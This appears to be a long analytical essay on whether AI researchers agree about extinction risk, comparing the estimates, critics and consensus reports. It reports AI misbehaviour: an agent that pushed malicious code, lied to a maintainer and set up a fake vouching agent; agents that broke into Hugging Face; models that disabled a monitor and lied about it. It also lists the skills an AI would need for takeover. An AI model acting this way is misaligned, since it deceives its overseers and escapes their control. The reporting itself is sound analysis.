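Wilkins (2026) argues in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board undermines his warning, because someone who really believed it would try to stop the company. Christiano says in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. His decision to join does not show that he is insincere, though whether he is right depends on how much influence one board member has.

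### Why Irving and Christiano expect disaster

Geoffrey Irving, who has left the AI Security Institute, has given one of the highest estimates of the risk from AI by anyone with long experience inside the labs. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes, "I believe there's about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

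Geoffrey Irving explained his concerns in an interview published by 80,000 Hours (2026) as *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. AI companies plan to train good character into their models, have models help supervise their successors, and monitor the results. Irving thinks this could work, but he worries that all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a "phase shift" once models surpass the people supervising them.

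An episode at DeepMind, in which a model's good behaviour did not carry over to a new domain, made Irving distrustful. His team's model, Sparrow, answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily produced horrible racist poems. Irving recalls debating this issue with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Much of the disagreement between Irving and the more hopeful people at the labs is still about that question. Developers can also try again after an experiment yields a weak model, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

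Irving names four skills an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its reasoning, and coordinating with other AI agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026, a summary of his essay). He considers these very close to what companies already train for.

Christiano gives two reasons for expecting a takeover. He thinks AI research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, and that the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also points out that companies train agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. In Toronto he cited a test by the AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers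 share software. When a human maintainer obstructed it, Field reports, the agent lied and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

A more capable system could do the same to governments. Christiano told his audience that it might recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people could not tell whether AI had caused the trouble or the government was abusing its power.

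His estimate of the risk of losing control has risen quickly. On 9 September he put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. By 16 November, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he had raised the one-year figure to about 10%. Between these estimates, he told Patel, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, as Constantin reports. Journalists have not always included his conditions. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible, and Wilkins shortened the period to "the next year or so".

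| Who | What might happen | By when | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI | No date | About 50% | Irving |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover, with the fastest possible development | 3 years | About 50% | Wells |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | Fortune |
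| Amodei | The future goes "really, really badly" | No date | 25% | Fortune |

These numbers measure different things, though they are often quoted side by side as if they were comparable. People could survive a takeover, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes in which nobody dies. The numbers do support the claim that several leading figures consider the danger serious.

### What a small chance would justify

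Gowers gives the simplest version of the argument from small chances. More than eight billion people are alive, so if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He does not claim to know that the risk is high. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried to be.

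This is a strong argument for research that costs little, but only if the research lowers the risk. It is a weaker argument for expensive measures, because they have to be weighed against their cost and other uses of the money. Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they don't calculate either. Irving, who wants a pause now, concedes that it would mean giving up the benefits of stronger models. He thinks that loss is bearable because the economy could spend years learning to use existing models.

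### Does building AI make someone an expert on its effects?

Critics object that knowing how to build AI doesn't make researchers good at predicting its effects on the world. How a network learns is a technical question, but whether humanity loses control also depends on governments, markets and armies. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered authority without "receipts". Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

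Irving replies that he is "not claiming precision". He uses 50% to convey that the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify the figure, since someone just as unsure could say 5%. The difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to halt an industry.

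The holders of this view have a stronger case when they talk about mechanisms, because people who train models are the right experts on whether training for reward teaches a model to cheat and whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Their expertise covers a model that cheats on a test, but not every step from there to a world that cannot switch it off. Chan and colleagues partly fill that gap by including an economist, a philosopher and a legal scholar among their authors.

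Bengio and colleagues also propose rules that don't depend on accurate forecasts. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to show that their systems keep risks within acceptable limits, which is easy for a weak system but hard for a powerful one. A legislator could vote for such a rule even if they thought Irving's estimate was ten times too high.

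## The case that a vocal minority is taken for the whole field

*Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached 150 million views in September 2026. Most people who saw it could not know how many other researchers shared his fear. Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor emeritus and a pioneer of machine learning, thinks very few do. Asked in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) whether young researchers really have this worry, he answered, "Not among researchers". He finds the worry among young company staff, many of whom, he said, are not really engineers.

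Jordan's answer is wrong if taken literally. The survey by Grace and colleagues found that many conference authors take the risk seriously, and so does Yoshua Bengio, who is a researcher by any definition. A more defensible version is that few researchers treat extinction as the most urgent problem (3% in the UCL survey), but those few are unusually well organised and get unusually wide press coverage, so the public assumes they represent the whole field.

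Four arguments support this case. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think warnings about existential risk rest on a technical mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others hold that AI's present harms matter more than existential risk. Some sociologically minded researchers argue that the writing on existential risk comes largely from one close-knit community. These critics don't form a majority with a shared position. LeCun and Ng oppose strict rules for model developers, for instance, while Gebru's side wants more regulation.

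### Researchers who reject the technical premise

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as Park (박지은, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Apart from mathematics and software, he said, today's AI replays knowledge that people have accumulated. It also doesn't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He said systems that can do this will need a new design, which his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many areas, so that no AI with superhuman powers suddenly appears and takes over.

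The exception for mathematics and software is large because AI research consists mostly of the two. The intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe requires only that AI become good at AI research, so a system that could not load a dishwasher might still design its successor. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that the exception also covers advanced original work. LeCun's case therefore depends more on his claim about gradual progress than on his claim about what current models lack.

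The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he writes of superintelligent AI, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He says they may be impossible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough to reach them. He dismisses the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s. But the idea's age doesn't count against it, because no machine could write useful software then, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Newport also published his essay on 10 September, before the autumn's mathematical results, which make it harder to argue that current methods are close to their limit but do not show that those methods lead to a machine able to outmanoeuvre governments.

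Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV in September that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He is one of the few sceptics to have given a number. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, half a million times lower than the 5% median from the survey by Grace and colleagues. By Gowers's arithmetic, that would mean an expected loss of about 800 lives, and almost any harm AI already does would deserve attention first.

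A probability as low as one in 10 million needs a strong argument, because it implies near-certainty about technology that nobody has built yet. If Hinton's 10% is a guess, so is this figure. Ng has said more about why people issue the warnings. He told the same forum that large companies hype fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and he discusses the incentives for doomsaying in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He sees the 2026 wave of warnings the same way, but Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting found people imitating Coxon's post and no sign of coordination.

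LeCun, one of the sceptics, blames the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents on poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents. He calls such incidents "totally preventable" and told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Jordan, another sceptic, calls the break-in bad engineering and says that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

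80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the same incidents as proof that "arguments that were once theoretical are now being borne out by reality", while conceding that they did no significant damage. The two readings overlap more than either side admits. An agent that uses stolen credentials to do "exactly" what it was asked is a fair example of the badly specified goals that Bengio and colleagues warned about. LeCun and Jordan are right that a better sandbox might have stopped these agents. It is still unclear whether sandboxes would contain a much more capable system, and an incident involving a badly built sandbox can't settle that. The comparison with engineering also matters for policy. LeCun said in Seoul that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, but aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before a jet carries passengers.

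### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan and his co-author Kapoor reject treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They do not think AI is overhyped autocomplete, however, and they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

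Their argument divides the path from a laboratory result to a change in society into three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal-scholarship journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with law firms. Training a new language model is invention, and using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion comes only when firms adopt the tool in large numbers, which requires them to change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Institutions would have time to notice problems and respond.

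The two authors have since said what would change their minds. In July 2026 Narayanan told the International Conference on Machine Learning that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In the talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he also says "We're not AI skeptics" and compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution.

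By November he and Kapoor had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check from long, messy tasks with no clear test of success. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at the first kind but think it lags badly at the second. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

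Because of this distinction, the framework is still consistent with much of what happened in 2026. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check, so Kapoor and colleagues would expect successes like the autumn's proofs. However, their rejected papers reflect models at one point in time, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. A run of accepted papers would be strong evidence against the view that no discontinuity is near.

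Slow diffusion protects society from disruption that depends on adoption, such as job losses, because employers have to buy the software and reorganise around it. The July break-in fits this argument less well, because Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it. For dangers of this kind, Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, meaning defences that work whether or not the models are well behaved, and they call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk. They regard alignment as only one of many defences.

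Their account also explains how two opposed groups could dominate the debate while sharing an assumption. Many AI chief executives predict that superintelligence will overcome every social obstacle and compress a century of progress into a few years. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics make the same prediction and differ only in fearing the result. A reader who follows both groups may never come across a researcher who doubts that prediction.

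*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay's argument is sound, just as Ng's remarks about incentives have no bearing on whether the case for worry is sound.

### Researchers who put present harms first

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google, examines the risks of ever larger language models, including the biases they absorb from their training text. Gebru wrote it with Bender, a linguist, and others. Later work in this tradition includes *Whose Safety?* (2026), on anti-Blackness and AI safety. Researchers in this group, often called the AI ethics community, study how automated systems affect people now, especially people with little power to object.

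Critics of the focus on extinction make two separate claims. The first is that documented harms deserve attention before speculative ones. This is partly a value judgement, and a person can accept it while believing that the extinction risk is real. The second is the causal claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from present harms. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023, and *Nature* ran an editorial that year urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy parties in the global North do most of the framing, while poorer countries already bear harms such as political disinformation in Kenya.

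Gary Marcus, who is not part of the ethics community, shares part of this position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that AI already causes harm and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made matters worse. But he welcomed Coxon's post for revealing what people inside the labs think.

*AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), suggests a way to connect the two sets of worries. It recommends focusing less on the worst AI could conceivably do and more on how people build it into institutions, because any future catastrophe would have to start there. The 2026 incidents support that advice. The Hugging Face break-in was a small but present harm, and it happened because a company had given capable agents weak containment. Loss of control is now hard to treat as wholly speculative. But the incidents don't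 reduce the harm from biased software, so they don't affect the claim about priorities.

Neither the AI safety community nor the AI ethics community is large. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics. By their keywords, 2,874 papers dealt only with safety and 2,959 only with ethics. Each group accounts for just under 3% of the total, and many of the safety papers concern ordinary reliability rather than extinction. If safety researchers are too few to speak for the field, ethics researchers are too.

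The two groups also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one side, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. But the split is less complete among individuals. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both sides, in some cases only once.

### One community behind much of the writing

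The sociological argument starts from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, that has formed since the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

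"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" describes how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student's friends, reading, career advice and job all come from one network. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, has ranked loss of control to AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

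Money also came through the network. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to such causes through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research, media projects and individuals until his exchange went bankrupt that year. Funders and labs also have personal ties. Forlini reports that LeCun pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun calls effective altruism "super toxic". Dario Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views.

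Ahmed and colleagues argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. This suggests that agreement within the community should count as fewer independent opinions than the number of people who agree. If the errors in *n* people's estimates have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. With 100 people and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Nobody has measured the correlation among safety researchers, but people who read the same books and forums probably share some errors.

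Other observers describe similar weaknesses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and of a small group's outsized influence on policy. It proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

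Defenders can reply that every young field looks like this. In the 2000s Hinton, LeCun and Bengio belonged to a small group working on neural networks, while much of the field had little interest in the approach. They shared funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, met regularly and encouraged one another, and they were right. When a belief spreads through social ties, agreement on it may be weak evidence, but the belief could still be true, so we have to examine the arguments.

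The community is also less uniform than the argument suggests, and its ideas are less original to it. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, though many did hold them. In 1960, some forty years before the community formed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late, after building their careers outside the community's forums and grants. Their support is therefore partly independent, although they have since taken up arguments that the community developed.

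Events in 2026 weakened the sociological argument in another way. Hugging Face, which has no stake in theories of extinction, reported the July break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Anyone can now examine an episode that did not originate in a forum post or a forecasting exercise. But the community still supplies much of the interpretation, which matters because sceptics explain the same episode differently.

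### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers have tested the claim about distraction more directly than any other part of this case. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, and nobody could take part twice.

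They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the prose similar across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

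The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and in the third the change was too small to distinguish from chance after correction for the number of tests. If attention to one danger drove out another, those ratings should have fallen.

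One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from zero. That estimate was precise enough to make a fall of 0.42 unlikely. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

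This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming coverage, because each participant read five short items and answered straight away. The study also doesn't test the most plausible way distraction could happen. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a funder has a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, not the policymakers who allocate hearings and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

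*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about institutions into steps. Extinction talk would have to cause the hype, the investment or the prominence of technology executives that critics complain of, and these would have to pull effort away from present harms. The link to investment looks weak, because ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear of extinction more simply. The link through executives is stronger. Executives who resist regulation and offer to police themselves could well divert lawmakers from present harms, though they could do that without mentioning extinction.

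Lawmakers' actions so far give the claim only limited support. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act names loss of control in the same recital as disinformation and accidents in critical infrastructure. A House of Lords committee in Britain called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, while accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Neither text shows how officials divide their time. To find out, someone would have to compare hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after extinction became a political subject, and allow for what else might have taken up officials' time instead.

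## The case that researchers agree on something narrower

Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich are all senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey of the evidence on AI's dangers. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%. Narayanan expects AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did. Dietterich declined to answer the survey by Grace and colleagues because he disliked how it framed extinction. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, helped write both editions of the report.

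Researchers who disagree widely about the odds of disaster can work on one document because most of it covers other things, such as how current systems behave in tests and what nobody has measured yet. On this view, researchers largely agree on the state of the evidence, its gaps and what to study next, but not on how likely a catastrophe is. A poll that collected only probability estimates would not show this agreement.

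Several groups have written documents to record this common ground. How much those documents prove depends on who chose the authors and what happened to objections.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes its first full edition as the work of 96 experts. Governments commissioned the report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Some of the nominees were officials, including Canada's chief science adviser and a member of the Emirati cabinet ministry. China's nominee came from its Academy of Sciences, and the American nominee came from the Department of Commerce.

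The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) had more than 100 contributors. It lists 29 nominating countries, which no longer include the United States.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then read a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government can veto the text. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Narayanan's name on it therefore means that he gave advice, not that he agrees with every sentence.

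The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mostly by describing it. In the first edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition is more specific in its chapter on loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting where it could do so.

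On the evidence available by December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. But there were early signs of trouble in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it.

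Contributors could agree on all of this and still disagree about what happens next. The second edition reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It also lists what is missing, including detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold and an agreed level of risk at which safeguards should become mandatory.

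The earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and noted how little research there was. The second full edition had many more experiments to cite, and Bengio told Transformer (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The experiments changed what contributors could jointly say about existing models, but the likelihood of extreme control failures remained in dispute in all three versions.

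Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions, argues that the report gathers evidence and notes existing agreement but doesn't form a consensus. When he wrote in 2025, he knew of no established process for reaching a scientific consensus on AI policy. His model for one is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without voting. When they can't agree, they use a fixed set of likelihood terms, each tied to a numerical range, and attach comments from authors and reviewers who dissent.

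The safety report has no comparable procedure. Its 2025 edition refers to a "broad consensus" that AI at the time could not escape human control, but nobody counted how many researchers agreed, so readers have to rely on the writers' judgement of the field. Bommasani expects critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much for a better process to work. He replies that a consensus need not cover everything, and that a good process would record debate and uncertainty as well as agreement.

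The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a new UN panel would cover wider concerns. We therefore can't infer from the 2026 edition's table of contents which harms its contributors consider most important.

### Agreement on what to study

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research topics that came out of a conference in April 2025, quotes the safety report's finding that experts disagree widely about losing control of AI. It treats this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of measuring the risk. This makes sense, because researchers who disagree about how large a risk is can still agree to measure it.

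But this argument only works for people who are unsure. Someone who shares Andrew Ng's estimate of a one-in-10-million chance of extinction would expect to learn almost nothing from research on it. They might still want the same experiments because they worry about criminals hijacking an AI agent. People can therefore agree on what to research for different reasons.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list after a second conference, held in May 2026. A 14-member steering committee oversaw the work. Five members, including Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua University public policy scholar Xue Lan, came from Chinese organisations. Others came from the Singaporean government, Western universities and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

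The drafters started from the safety report and other recent research agendas. They sent their text to the committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They aimed to keep the points on which a diverse group broadly agreed. Their account of the process doesn't mention any record of proposals that participants rejected, so readers can see only the ones that were kept.

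The agreed topics fall into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

One of the most urgent topics is how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that the outputs of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's real behaviour. People need trustworthy tests whether or not they expect AI to stay under control. Other topics include checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI, and measuring how much a model would help a person trying to make a biological weapon.

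Competitors could agree to this list partly because they give up little by doing so. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers. They also excluded AI policy research, which removed an obvious source of conflict. Even so, they touch on policy in their summary, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways of holding developers to account.

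The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone much further. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, who all also sat on the Singapore committee, convene these small, invitation-only meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Participants draft a statement together and sign it by name. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which included copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their developers. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

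The Dialogues' statements warn of catastrophe without estimating its probability, so they are consistent with the narrower view. But they also advocate policies, and scientists who consider the danger imaginary are unlikely to attend the meetings. The statements show that some senior scientists in China and the West share the same fears, but they tell us little about the thousands of other researchers in either place.

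### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They represent 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Other members include a philosopher of technology and a scholar of children's lives online, so the panel covers more than AI research.

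Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review their findings. Their task is to document evidence as well as "consensus and disagreements", without prescribing policy. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and says that no member has to endorse every point.

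The panel mainly warns that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. It finds that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence is accumulating that they sometimes don't. Governments' experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to show them.

These findings are about what is known, and they imply that nobody can rule out a disaster, but not that one is likely. The panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so Shein's headline is fair, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast. When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the report, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That was a politician's legitimate advice based on the findings, but it was not itself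 a finding.

The panel records disagreement unevenly. On the economy, it gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages. It also cites both an American study that found relative job losses of about 15% among young workers in exposed occupations and Danish data showing almost no effect. In its discussion of AI agents, however, it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, without giving a range of expert opinion. The 2026 safety report, also led by Bengio, had described that range five months earlier. The panel should have included it, since it exists partly to document disagreement.

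### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio says that researchers had long warned about the combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

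The conditions closely match those in the safety report from February, so the panel did not invent them to fit the incident. But because Bengio led both projects, the match isn't independent confirmation.

The panel's "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan, who blamed careless engineering, could accept most of that. The panel also raises a "more insidious and grave concern" that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. LeCun rejects this reading because he thinks the agents did what people asked them to do.

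The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, particularly as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. The panel is applying the narrower view to a real event. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50% and Ng's estimate of one in 10 million both depend on assumptions that the breach can't confirm.

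The panel also uses a weaker definition of loss of control than the safety report. The panel's brief defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, whereas the safety report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped and resisted its operators for an afternoon might meet the panel's definition but not the safety report's. So even two documents that Bengio oversaw may not meet Miller's condition that the parties mean the same thing by their words.

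Thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). This brief contains the panel members' strongest statement so far about losing control of AI, and it went through their quickest procedure. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

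### Opponents who wrote an essay together

The best evidence of agreement between camps comes from a much smaller group. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. Readers took the two works as opposites, and Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in their newsletter why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between them (AI as Normal Technology, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*).

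In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay from conversations with both camps, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied it represented their views. They published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that November.

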